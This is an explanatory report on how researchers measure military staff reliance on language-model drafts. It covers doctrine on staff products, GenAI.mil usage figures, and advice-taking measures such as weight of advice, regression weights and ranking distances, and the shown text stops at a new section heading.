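# Measuring reliance on language-model drafts in military staff work

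## What is a staff product, and what does relying on a draft of one mean?

A military staff is the group of officers and enlisted specialists who help a commander plan and run operations. Much of its output is written documents, called staff products, such as assessments of the enemy, comparisons of possible plans, and orders to subordinate units. Since late 2025, the US military has given its personnel wide access to large language models, which are programs that generate text in response to written requests. Some staffs now have a model write the first version of a product and then edit it themselves. That first version is the draft, which an officer may keep, change or throw away.

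Research on how far people rely on AI developed around a simpler case, in which a machine gives one answer and a person accepts or rejects it. An officer rarely accepts or rejects a whole draft. She cuts a paragraph, moves a boundary, keeps the sentence about fuel and passes the result to a colleague who changes it again. Nobody can easily tell from the finished document whether the draft shaped the plan or only saved some typing. The two main substitutes for the older measures are weight of advice, which comes from psychological experiments on how people use advice, and a family of measures of how much draft text survives editing. To judge either, a reader needs to know what staffs write and what relying on a draft of it would mean.

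### One mission through the planning process

Army staffs plan using a seven-step method called the military decision-making process. Under the Army definition reprinted by The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks, staffs work to understand the situation and the mission, develop and compare possible plans, and produce a written plan or order. Army doctrine writers have put the procedure, the formats for orders and the guidance on running estimates in one manual, Field Manual 5-0, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

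In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, whose brigade drafted orders with AI at Fort Polk, describe how the commander and staff divide the work of planning. The commander directs it by framing the problem, defining the end state, choosing the decisive operation and accepting risk. The staff supports it by keeping the estimates, comparing the options and turning the commander's guidance into documents that other people can act on.

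Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to stop an enemy force from crossing a river. The river has two bridges, one to the east and one to the west, and the division expects the attack in 72 hours. Under the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, the brigade headquarters must leave two-thirds of that time for its battalions to make their own plans, so its staff has 24 hours.

The first step is receipt of the mission. Each staff section (personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and so on) updates its running estimate, which is its continuous assessment of the situation in its own field. The intelligence section's estimate covers where the enemy is and what they could do next, and the logistics section's covers how much fuel and ammunition the brigade holds and how fast it will use them. Each section writes its own estimate, and the section's chief is responsible for it. The commander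 hears the estimate's conclusions in briefings but does not sign it. The staff also sends the battalions a warning order, a short notice of what is coming, so they can start preparing.

In mission analysis, the second step, the staff works out what tasks the division's order requires. Some are stated, such as holding the river line, and others are implied, such as getting explosives to the bridges in case the brigade must destroy them. The staff also lists its facts and assumptions, for instance that vehicles cannot ford the river at this time of year, and proposes a one-sentence mission statement. The commander approves or rewrites that sentence, adds his intent, and tells the staff what kind of plan he wants.

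Planners then develop courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission, each worked out in enough detail to compare with the others. Here one might put most of the brigade on the river bank at both bridges, while another might hold the bank lightly and keep a strong reserve on high ground to strike whatever gets across. In the fourth step the staff war-games each candidate, playing the brigade's action, the enemy's reaction and the brigade's reply. They might find that the reserve would take forty minutes to reach the western bridge, and move it. In the fifth step the staff compares the candidates against criteria fixed earlier and makes a recommendation. In the sixth the commander decides. He may take the recommended course, alter it, combine two, or send the staff back to begin again.

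The last step produces the operations order, which sets out what subordinate units are to do. It has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The plans or operations officers assemble the order, but many people write parts of it. The intelligence section supplies most of the information about the enemy in the situation paragraph, and the logistics section writes most of the sustainment paragraph. The executive officer, who runs the staff, checks that the parts agree, and the commander approves and signs the order.

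That signature makes the commander responsible for every line, though he did not write most of them and chose among options that other people framed. A draft can therefore affect the plan well before anything reaches him. If a model's text sets the assumption about the ford or supplies one of the two courses of action, it has narrowed his choice, even though he formally keeps the authority to decide.

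Staffs do not always carry out the planning process well without AI. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for commanders and staffs, is meant to reverse poor planning trends seen in the Army's training exercises. The alternative to an AI draft is the hurried work that people already produce, and a staff short of time has good reason to want a draft.

### How widely the US military uses language models

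Most of the publicly available figures concern GenAI.mil, the portal the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) uses to give service members, civilians and contractors access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department has since added ChatGPT and Grok.

In June 2026, press reports differed on what the Pentagon's figure of 1.5 million AI users meant. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million *daily* users. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported that 1.5 million personnel, about 43% of the workforce, used AI, but did not say how often. Both reports trace back to a remark on 12 June by Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, who told an audience at a Washington think tank that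 1.5 million of 3.5 million people were "using AI every day" (transcript in Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026).

Judging by the department's other statements, Michael's figure of 1.5 million was almost certainly the total number of people who had used the platform, not the number who used it daily. In February, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported that the platform had passed one million "unique users". In April, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, gave a count of more than 1.2 million "discrete users" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a figure of 1.3 million unique users, according to AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google sponsored. Eleven days after Michael spoke, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office wrote that over 1.6 million personnel "have used"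 the platform (CDAO, 2026). If 1.5 million people had been using it daily, nearly everyone who had ever tried it would have been using it every day.

On 22 September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The counts of 1.3 to 1.5 million therefore cover people who had used the platform at least once. Hegseth's numbers fit this reading, since he also cited 77 million prompts over six months, or about 59 for each of his 1.3 million users, a little more than two a week. The daily-user figure is one official's estimate and doesn't come from a published log.

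*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published two days after Mazol spoke, cites a top defence official for a weekly figure that is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. Either several hundred thousand people joined within days or the officials were counting different things. Mazol's total continues the earlier series.

None of these counts separates operations orders from job descriptions, which are probably far more common. Michael's examples were job descriptions and reports to Congress, the latter cut from 200 hours of staff time to five. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that he was talking about "the average employee" and not about the people fighting in Central Command. The Department of War does list planning and logistics, along with policy and administration, among the unclassified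 work it wants ChatGPT to support. Some units have also built tools for particular documents. One Pentagon team made an agent for spot reports (brief accounts of an incident), and the team's leader claims it cut reporting from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

Officials want the practice to reach operational planning. At the Hudson Institute, Michael said that writing orders in a conflict takes several weeks and that he would like to cut this to an hour. Mazol said that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Nobody has published data on the quality of the output, and The Next Web noted in June that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or internal assessments for GenAI.mil. The adoption figures show that many people have the tool and that a good number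 use it constantly, but they don't show how much any plan depends on a draft.

### Trust, reliance and the two usual measures

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) follows a long line of automation research in distinguishing trust from reliance, which people often treat as the same thing. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone or something because one expects it to perform well, while reliance is a behaviour, what a person does with the output.

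Officers may rely on a model's draft more or less than their trust in the model would suggest. A logistics officer who thinks the model is bad at arithmetic may still leave its fuel figure in the order because it is 3 a.m. and the order is due at 4. Her colleague may think highly of the model but rework every number because he was taught to. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system, and both apply to a staff working around the clock. A questionnaire about trust would therefore wrongly rank the colleague as the one who relies more on the model.

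Experiments that observe reliance directly have mostly used short tasks with a fixed set of answers. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the machine's. For example, if an analyst sees a model's labels while sorting 20 photographed vehicles into tanks and trucks, and her final labels match the model's on 16, agreement is 16/20, or 80%.

Agreement is a flawed measure of reliance because the analyst might have given most of those 16 answers without help. Switch fraction addresses this by using the answers people give before they see the advice. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the machine's answer. If the analyst labels all 20 vehicles alone, disagrees with the model on 10, and then adopts its label on 6 of those, the switch fraction is 6/10, or 60%.

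Both results can describe the same session. She matched the model on 10 vehicles before she saw its labels and on 6 more afterwards, for a total of 16. Agreement counts all 16 as reliance on the model. Switch fraction is a better measure for a task like this one because it uses only the cases where the model's advice could have changed her mind.

### Why these measures fail on a plan

The decisions in a plan depend on one another, so counting them as separate answers can make reliance look much lower or much higher than it was. In the river defence, suppose a model drafts an order containing five decisions: the enemy will attack at the eastern bridge, the strongest battalion goes there, the reserve waits behind it, fuel moves up the eastern road, and the engineers prepare the eastern bridge first. The brigade's planner has seen a new report and believes the attack will come in the west. She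 changes that judgement, keeps the draft's reasoning, and moves everything else to match. Her order agrees with the draft on none of the five decisions, although she disputed only one. Another planner accepts without thinking that the attack will come in the east, then works out the other four decisions for himself and reaches the same answers as the draft. His order agrees with the draft on all five decisions, although he took only one from the model.

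Switch fraction is also hard to apply because it requires a first answer formed without the model. Officers seldom work that way with a language model. A planner types a half-formed idea, reads the response, asks for a version with a larger reserve, pastes in a paragraph from the division's order and asks again. By the fourth exchange, her view and the model's text have each changed in response to the other, and an experimenter can no longer identify a point "before advice". At the extreme, she dictates a finished concept and has the model put it into five paragraphs. She will then agree with the draft almost entirely, because the content was already hers.

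A staff product also passes through several people. For example, the intelligence officer rewrites the enemy paragraph, the logistics officer replaces the fuel figure, the executive officer restores the old figure because it matches an annex, and the commander signs. Agreement between the draft and the signed order results from what all four did, so a researcher can't tell from it which of them relied on the draft. The commander may not even know which sentences came from a model.

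A last problem is interpreting the score. Agreement and switch fraction can both be computed without knowing the right answer. But to say that the analyst relied *too much*, an experimenter must know which vehicles were really tanks, and so which switches helped and which hurt. There is no such answer key for the defence of a river. Two competent staffs would write different orders, both might be sound, and a single battle would not show which was better, because its outcome would also depend on what the enemy did.

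Ibrahim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about language models in general. They argue that most existing measures come from experiments with models that predict a label, and that three features of language models break the assumptions behind those measures. The first is interactive use. Reliance may build up over many turns, and a model can influence how a person frames a problem without making a recommendation that the person could accept or refuse. The second is long output, which may be right in one place and wrong in another. A user can take the topic and reject the facts, or keep one sentence out of ten, so the unit of reliance may be a word, a sentence or a whole line of thought. The third is generality. People use the same model to look up a fact and to weigh a career choice, and what counts as a good result differs so much between such tasks that no single standard of appropriate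 reliance covers them all.

Their objection to single-point measures, which reduce reliance to one accept-or-reject observation, rests on a small example. A person must choose between options A and B, and reads a model's argument for A. If she finds the argument convincing but still picks B, an agreement score counts this as no reliance. If she rejects the argument but picks A for her own reasons, the score counts this as reliance. In both cases the score records her choice but not what the model contributed to her thinking. An officer comparing two courses of action is in the same position, with many more arguments to consider.

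The paper proposes a set of measures rather than a single score. These include edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another), similarity of meaning at the level of sentences and paragraphs, and records of how a user's text changes from turn to turn. The paper also proposes observing whether people check what they are told, including in controlled studies with planted errors, and judging reliance by whether users achieved what they set out to do.

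*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance* makes a stronger case against the old measures of reliance than for its new ones. Examples are enough to show that the old measures can go wrong, and the river order provides further examples. Showing that the new measures track reliance better would take experiments, and the paper is a position paper that reports none. Edit distance, one of the new measures, handles long text and partial acceptance well, but it measures changes in wording, and an officer can keep a draft's wording for reasons unrelated to its plan. The paper also acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence so far of overreliance on language models, and attributes this partly to the lack of valid measures. That may be so, but without valid measures it is equally possible that there is less overreliance than the paper suggests.

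### Reliance, convenience use and verification

In this report, reliance means letting a draft determine part of a staff product's content or decisions, so that a different draft would have led to different content. Convenience use means taking wording or layout from a draft while working out the content independently. Verification means checking the draft's content against sources, orders or one's own analysis.

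Suppose a draft order states that the brigade will need 90,000 litres of fuel by the second evening. One officer leaves the sentence in because the figure looks about right. If the draft had given 70,000, the final order would have too, so he relied on the draft. A second officer had already calculated 90,000 an hour earlier and keeps the sentence because it is already typed. This is convenience use, since the officer would have corrected a different number and kept the wording. A third officer has no figure of her own, but she works it out from the consumption tables and finds that the draft is correct. She has verified the number and would have caught an error, so she did not rely on the draft for it, although she may have relied on the draft for the idea that fuel on the second evening needed checking.

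All three officers hand in the same sentence, so comparing the draft with the order cannot distinguish them. They differ in what each would have written had the draft been different. Reliance in this sense is a claim about a case that did not happen, and supporting it requires a study design, or at least some record of how the officer worked. Verification is easier to observe because looking something up leaves traces, but it covers only what the officer thought to look up, so an officer can check every statement in a draft and still not ask why it contains no third course of action.

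Much of the literature uses "reliance" more broadly than this. In many experiments it means any acceptance of a machine's output, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that for open-ended writing, the number of words or suggestions a user adopts may be a suitable measure. In this broad sense, all three fuel officers relied on the draft to the same degree. That sense is reasonable for studying how much a tool gets used, but it is a poor guide to who made the plan, because it includes an officer who only borrowed a sentence and leaves out one who rewrote every line of a draft but kept its scheme for holding the river.

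## How do psychologists measure the weight people give to advice?

A finished order does not show what the officer would have written from a different draft. Psychologists who study advice partly solve this problem by asking a person for an answer before and after giving the advice, then measuring how far the answer moved. Their usual score, weight of advice, is the movement toward the advice as a fraction of the distance between the first answer and the advice. They designed it for single numbers such as dates, distances and forecasts, so applying it to a plan takes further steps.

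### The judge-advisor design

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the judge-advisor design in 1995. According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), they thought research on group decisions mostly studied groups of equals, while research on individual decisions left other people out. Neither fits a situation in which one person advises while another decides and answers for the result. Treffenstädt counts staff work among the settings where this happens.

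In the experiment, a participant called the judge answers a question alone. The judge then sees an answer from one or more advisors and gives a final answer, but is free to keep the first one. In many of these studies the advisor is not present. As Treffenstädt points out, the "advice" is often a computer-generated number or an answer from an earlier experiment.

Stored answers let the experimenter control exactly what each judge sees, but they also remove most of the social pressure to take advice. Harvey and Fischer suggested in 1997 that people take at least a little of any advice because an advisor they ignore may stop offering it. In a military staff, a major who ignores a colonel's estimate still has to work with the colonel. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, covered 143 studies published between 2006 and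 2020 and found two distinct literatures, one of laboratory experiments and one of observational research inside organisations. The weights reported below all come from experiments.

When the question has a fixed set of answers, researchers usually count how often the final answer matches the advice, which is the agreement score from the vehicle-sorting example. That score is coarse. Over ten decisions it can only move in steps of ten percentage points, and it cannot show that someone moved part of the way. Many researchers therefore prefer questions with numerical answers, for which they can use this formula:

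weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose an engineer officer estimates that a brigade will need 10 hours to cross a river. A model's advice is 16 hours, and she settles on 12. She has moved 2 of the 6 hours between her estimate and the model's, so her weight of advice is 2/6, or 0.33. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the model's.

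The same formula can be rearranged to give the final judgement as a weighted average. Here, two-thirds of her own 10 hours plus one-third of the model's 16 comes to 12. The weight can also be used to predict what she would have decided with different advice. If the model's estimate had been 22 hours and she had still given it a weight of one-third, she would have settled on 14. Weight of advice is therefore close to reliance, in the sense of letting the draft settle part of the content, but only if her weight would have stayed the same for different advice. Experiments show that the weight often changes when the advice is far from the person's own estimate.

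### Where the formula goes wrong

The table gives the officer's first case and three others that cause problems. Truncation, in the last column, is a common fix in which researchers count weights above 1 as 1 and weights below 0 as 0.

| Initial estimate (hours) | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | After truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | undefined | left out |
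| 15 | 16 | 18 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 16 | 7 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the second row the advice equals her initial estimate, so the formula divides by zero and the researcher has to drop the case. Dropping it loses information, because advice that confirms an estimate can still change what a person does. She might at first think the crossing could take 10 to 22 hours and, after seeing the model's matching figure, feel sure it will take between 15 and 17. Her best guess has not moved, but she may now cut the spare time from the schedule. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, distinguish revising a best guess from revising the range of outcomes a person thinks likely. They argue that the field's focus on best guesses has led to a narrow idea of what it means to heed advice.

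In the third row, the advice is close to the initial estimate but not equal to it. She starts at 15 hours, sees 16 and finishes at 18, perhaps because a second look at the question reminded her of a crossing that went badly. Her weight is 3/1, or 3.0. If nine colleagues each have a weight of 0.3, including her raises the group's mean from 0.30 to 0.57, although her 3-hour revision may have had nothing to do with the advice. Truncation lowers the mean to 0.37, but it treats her as someone who adopted the advice exactly.

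In the last row she moves away from the advice, from 10 hours to 7. Truncation changes her weight from −0.5 to 0, the same score as someone who ignored the advice. It also raises averages. If one officer has a weight of 0.5 and another has −0.5, their mean is 0 before truncation and 0.25 after.

These faults have made little difference in some experiments. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students to date historical events and found that over 95% of final estimates fell between the initial estimate and the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran an online forecasting game with 69 people as part of a university course. The initial forecast and the advice differed by less than five units, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, in only 3 of the 414 rounds with one source of advice. Truncating the weights or dropping the rounds with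 small gaps changed the mean weights by at most 0.03.

Yaniv's students were often wrong by half a century, so the advice usually differed greatly from their first answers. Experienced officers working from the same planning tables as the model would often start with an estimate close to the model's, and dividing by such a small difference would make the measure much less stable.

The average weight can also mislead, even when each individual weight is sound. A mean of 0.5 may come from ten officers who each revised an estimate of 10 hours to 13 after receiving advice of 16, or from five who kept 10 and five who switched to 16. If 16 is badly wrong, all ten officers in the first case have a moderate error, while five in the second have the whole error in their plans.

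Real data look more like the second group than the average suggests. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people revising an estimate tend to choose one of the two numbers rather than average them. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. Yaniv's students had a mean weight of 0.27, but the weight was between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 20% of the 450 answers. It was 0.3 or lower in 58% and 0.7 or higher in the other 22%.

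### Regression weights and models of choosing

One repair is to stop dividing case by case and estimate a single weight from all the cases together. Liu and Sinchaisri did this with a regression, which finds the weight *w* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

sum over all cases of [(final − initial) − *w* × (advice − initial)]²

Without limits on *w*, the regression estimate is an average of the individual weights in which each case counts in proportion to the square of its gap. The officer who went from 10 to 12 after advice of 16 has a weight of 0.33, and the one who went from 15 to 18 after the same advice has a weight of 3.0. The ordinary mean of these weights is 1.67, which is close to neither. The officers' gaps are 6 hours and 1 hour, so the first counts 36 times as much as the second in the regression, and the estimate is 15/37, or 0.41.

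The regression handles tiny gaps well, but it measures something slightly different because the people who disagreed most with the advice dominate the result. Liu and Sinchaisri's game shows how much this can matter. Participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After making an initial forecast, they saw a recommendation that the researchers had fixed beforehand. Its label said it came from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert. Each label appeared alone in two rounds.

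| Label on the advice | Mean weight of advice | Regression weight (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.38 | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) |

Both columns summarise the same forecasts. By the mean weight, people moved less than halfway towards every source, and least towards enterprise AI, but by the regression weight they moved more than halfway, and furthest towards enterprise AI. The regression weights are higher because participants tended to move a larger share of the way towards advice that was further from their own forecast. Neither ranking of the sources is reliable, because the confidence intervals overlap heavily and none of the differences between the mean weights was statistically significant. A reader given a single figure for the weight of AI advice needs to know which calculation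 produced it.

Liu and Sinchaisri's regression estimates a single weight for everybody. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-Effects Regression Weights for Advice Taking*, propose a version that also estimates how the weight varies from person to person and from question to question. It still describes each revision as a weighted average and does not identify people who simply chose one of the numbers instead of averaging them.

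Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model that does. It has two stages. A person first declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or decides to compromise. Only those who compromise reach the second stage, where they settle on a weight between 0 and 1. The model estimates the probability of each choice and, separately, the average weight among the compromisers. The overall mean then follows:

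mean weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight among compromisers

Suppose 40% of officers decline a language model's estimate, 20% adopt it, and the remaining 40% compromise with an average weight of 0.4. The mean weight is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.36. A staff in which every officer compromises at 0.36 has the same mean, though none of its officers declines the estimate or adopts it outright. Himmelstein and Budescu fitted the statistical model to three earlier data sets, and in each the weights peaked at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between.

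The first-stage choice has been described as low effort and the averaging as high effort. These labels are plausible for quick laboratory questions but may not suit staff work, where an officer may adopt the model's crossing time unchanged because she has spent an hour verifying it.

### How far people move towards advice

In most of these experiments, people move less than halfway toward the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu say the mean weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. Treffenstädt calls this discounting of advice one of the most robust findings in the field, citing Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review, *Advice taking and decision-making*.

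In the first of Yaniv's experiments, 30 students answered 15 questions about events of the last 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again with their own answer and another student's, which the computer had drawn at random from a pool of 50. They earned a small bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. The advisors were slightly more accurate, with an average error of about 50 years, compared with 56 for the students they advised. Weighting both answers equally would therefore have been sensible, but 28 of the 30 students gave the advice a mean weight below 0.5.

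The students got most of the benefit of the advice even though they discounted it. With a mean weight of 0.27, the advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Raising the weight by 0.17 for every answer would have reduced the error by only a further 3 to 6%, a gain too small to be statistically significant.

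Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the advisor's. Consistent with this, the students whose first answers were more accurate gave the advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the less accurate half, presumably because they could recall more support for their answers. Another explanation is that people think too highly of their own opinions. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* compared the two explanations and found neither adequate. Its participants knew how to average, since they did so when combining two other people's estimates, but they often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, even though they had the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

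The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the person's initial answer. In Yaniv's second experiment, with 48 people, the computer chose advice that was near to, moderately far from or very far from each participant's own answer. Among the more knowledgeable half, the weight fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice. Among the rest, the weights were 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49 from nearest to farthest, with no clear pattern. A person who knows little may have no grounds to judge distant advice unreasonable, which might also explain why the participants in Liu and Sinchaisri's game moved further when the gap was large.

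In the experiments of *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, people estimated distances between European capitals and discounted advice that was too similar to their own answer, as well as advice that was too different. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed these data and attributed the low weight of similar advice to people who declined it outright. An officer who estimated 15 hours may see no point in changing her figure to the model's 16, and her weight of 0 would then not measure her opinion of the model.

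Discounting does not protect people from bad advice. In a third experiment, Yaniv generated the advice by shifting each of the 76 participants' own answers up or down by a fixed number of years, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. People gave the misleading advice weights between 0.18 and 0.34, only a little below the 0.27 to 0.42 they gave the helpful advice. Across all the questions, the advice hardly improved their accuracy. However, the participants had no warning that some of the advice was misleading, and it is reasonable to give some weight to what looks like a fellow student's answer.

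*On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which people moved their estimates towards advice even though the researchers had introduced it as useless. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, whether or not it carries any information. The effect remained after they accounted for any deliberate use of the advice.

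If the same thing happens in a headquarters, a planner who knows that the model invented a crossing time could still be drawn towards it when she works out her own. The effect also means that a positive weight of advice does not show that a person trusted the advice or even meant to use it. Telling officers to disregard a number in a draft would not be enough to remove its influence.

### Advice from a machine

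Researchers compared human judgement with machine advice long before language models existed. According to Yaniv, Lim and O'Connor found in 1995 that people gave their own forecasts about twice the weight they gave a statistical forecast. Treffenstädt adds that the statistical forecasts were better than people's own, and that people discounted them even after learning the outcomes. Later work found both algorithm aversion, in which people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and algorithm appreciation, in which they prefer its advice to a person's.

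*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) is the main source for the second effect. The researchers gave people numerical advice and told them it came from either an algorithm or other people. Lay participants gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. In one experiment, the researchers also tested national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work. They gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

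In Himmelstein and Budescu's two-stage model, the label has its effect in the first stage. Lay and expert participants were both more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm, but the label did not drive how far the compromisers moved. This is compatible with the professionals' lower overall weight, since the label result compares sources of advice and the overall weight compares groups of people. It also suggests that where people favour machine advice, the higher average weight comes mainly from people adopting it outright.

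Asking people which source they prefer is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people's stated preference predicted neither whether they used the advice nor how they used it. This fits the distinction between trust and reliance, and it is a reason not to judge how much a staff depends on a model by what its officers say about the model.

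The mean weights of 0.38 to 0.44 in Liu and Sinchaisri's game are the most recent figures, and they are above the usual range. The difference can't be attributed to AI, because the human-expert label had the highest mean of the three and the game differed from older experiments in other ways, including feedback on the true outcome after each of the rounds that produced these weights. All participants also saw the sources in the same order, each with a different forecasting task, so the effect of a label can't be separated from the effect of its task. No AI system produced any of the advice, so the results for AI show only how students responded to a number labelled "AI".

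Another part of the game bears on whether people look at the advice at all, which weight of advice does not measure. In ten rounds, participants could see the personal AI's forecast only if they typed a code before a time limit. With a four-character code and ten seconds to enter it, they obtained the advice in 51% of rounds. With ten characters and eight seconds, they obtained it in 20%, although they had tried in 42%. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it, and three obtained it every time. If people give advice a weight of 0.4 but open it only half the time, it moves their judgements by an average of 0.2 of the distance to the advice. An experiment that shows everyone the advice will therefore overstate the effect of a tool that some staff never open.

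### Identifying aircraft

The best-known experiment on AI advice in a security setting measured whether people switched answers, rather than weight of advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked people to identify an aircraft as belonging to their own country or to an adversary. After a first answer, some participants saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answer. The researchers looked at switching because, with only two possible answers, participants could not move part of the way toward a suggestion.

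People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to the AI's suggestions. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine too readily, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on language models could make some of them more deferential.

It is uncertain whether military officers would respond the same way. The participants were 9,000 adults from the general public of nine countries, who were not recruited for military training or experience. They had no unit to protect, no commander to answer to and no other reports to check the suggestion against. In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, national-security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which is a reason to expect trained staff to behave differently from the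 public. However, those professionals were making numerical forecasts, not identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile.

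## Can weight of advice be calculated for a military plan?

Weight of advice looks the easiest of the older reliance measures to adapt to staff work. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is the only one that extends beyond a fixed set of answers, and give the example of a person who moves a numerical score towards a machine's. An operations order is not a number, so a researcher applying the formula to one has to define the distance between two plans. She also has to know what the officer thought before he read the draft.

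### Weighing the numbers separately

One approach is to calculate a weight of advice for each number in a product. Suppose the planner in the river defence writes down three figures before she reads a model's draft, then revises them afterwards.

| Figure | Before | Draft | Final | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the reserve to reach the western bridge | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Probability that the enemy attacks in the east | 50% | 90% | 60% | 0.25 |
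| Attackers per defender at the eastern bridge | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |

Her mean weight is 0.42, but it depends on how the staff writes the force ratio. As defenders per attacker, the same three figures are 1, 1/3 and 1/2. On that scale she has moved three-quarters of the way to the draft instead of half, and her mean rises to 0.50, although her judgement is the same. For probabilities, a weight calculated from percentages also differs from one calculated from odds. A researcher should therefore choose the scales before seeing any results.

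An average across the parts of a plan can also count one decision several times, because the parts depend on one another. A planner who accepts the draft's position for the reserve will also change its travel time, fuel and departure time. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that their regression weights could help with "multidimensional belief updating", in which a person revises several beliefs together. However, the findings they revisit concern algorithm aversion, advice taking and people amending each other's estimates, not linked parts of a plan.

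The larger omission is everything in the plan that isn't a number, such as the choice of bridge, the assumption that vehicles cannot ford the river and the absence of a third course of action. A planner could take her whole scheme from the draft, recalculate every figure and end up with weights near zero.

### Comparing rankings of courses of action

Rankings show which plan the staff prefers, a decision the numbers leave out. Suppose an officer first ranks three courses of action A, B, C. The draft ranks them C, B, A, and his final ranking is B, A, C. His first ranking differs from the draft's on all three pairs (A and B, A and C, B and C). His final ranking adopts the draft's order for one of those pairs, placing B above A, so his weight of advice is 1/3.

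Statisticians call the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order the Kendall distance. Another standard measure, Spearman's footrule, adds up how many places apart each item is in the two rankings. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, used the footrule to build a ranking version of weight of advice. They asked 240 US investors to rank three anonymised drug companies, discuss them with a language model, and rank them again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. Their formula divides the movement towards the model's ranking by the initial gap:

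weight = (initial distance from the advice − final distance from the advice) / initial distance from the advice

By this formula the officer's weight is 0. Course A has moved one place closer to its position in the draft, but B has moved one place further from its own, so the footrule distance is still 4. Whether to use 1/3 or 0 depends on whether the researcher wants to measure preferences between pairs of courses or places in the list.

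Neither version gives extra weight to first place, which matters most to a commander choosing one plan. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) uses weighted forms of both distances, in which a swap near the top counts more than one near the bottom. Even a weighted distance would not show that the officer's top choice changed from A to B when the draft's was C, so a researcher would need to report the top choice separately.

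Another difficulty with this example is that any change the officer made would have reduced the number of disputed pairs, because the draft completely reversed his ranking. If he put B above A because a colleague reported that the road for A was flooded, his weight of advice would still be 1/3. Rahman and colleagues reduced this problem by rotating the model through all six possible rankings, regardless of what the participant had chosen. Changes of mind unrelated to the model's argument should then roughly cancel across participants.

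Participants moved towards the model's ranking. Their average movement divided by the average initial gap was 0.37 when the model argued in general terms and 0.56 when it tied its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values. Participants who received the tailored arguments did not rate the model as measurably more trustworthy. Weight of advice could not be calculated for another 35 of the 240 participants, because they had agreed with the model's ranking from the start.

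A ranking also misses any influence the model had by writing the candidates in the first place.

### Treating texts as points in space

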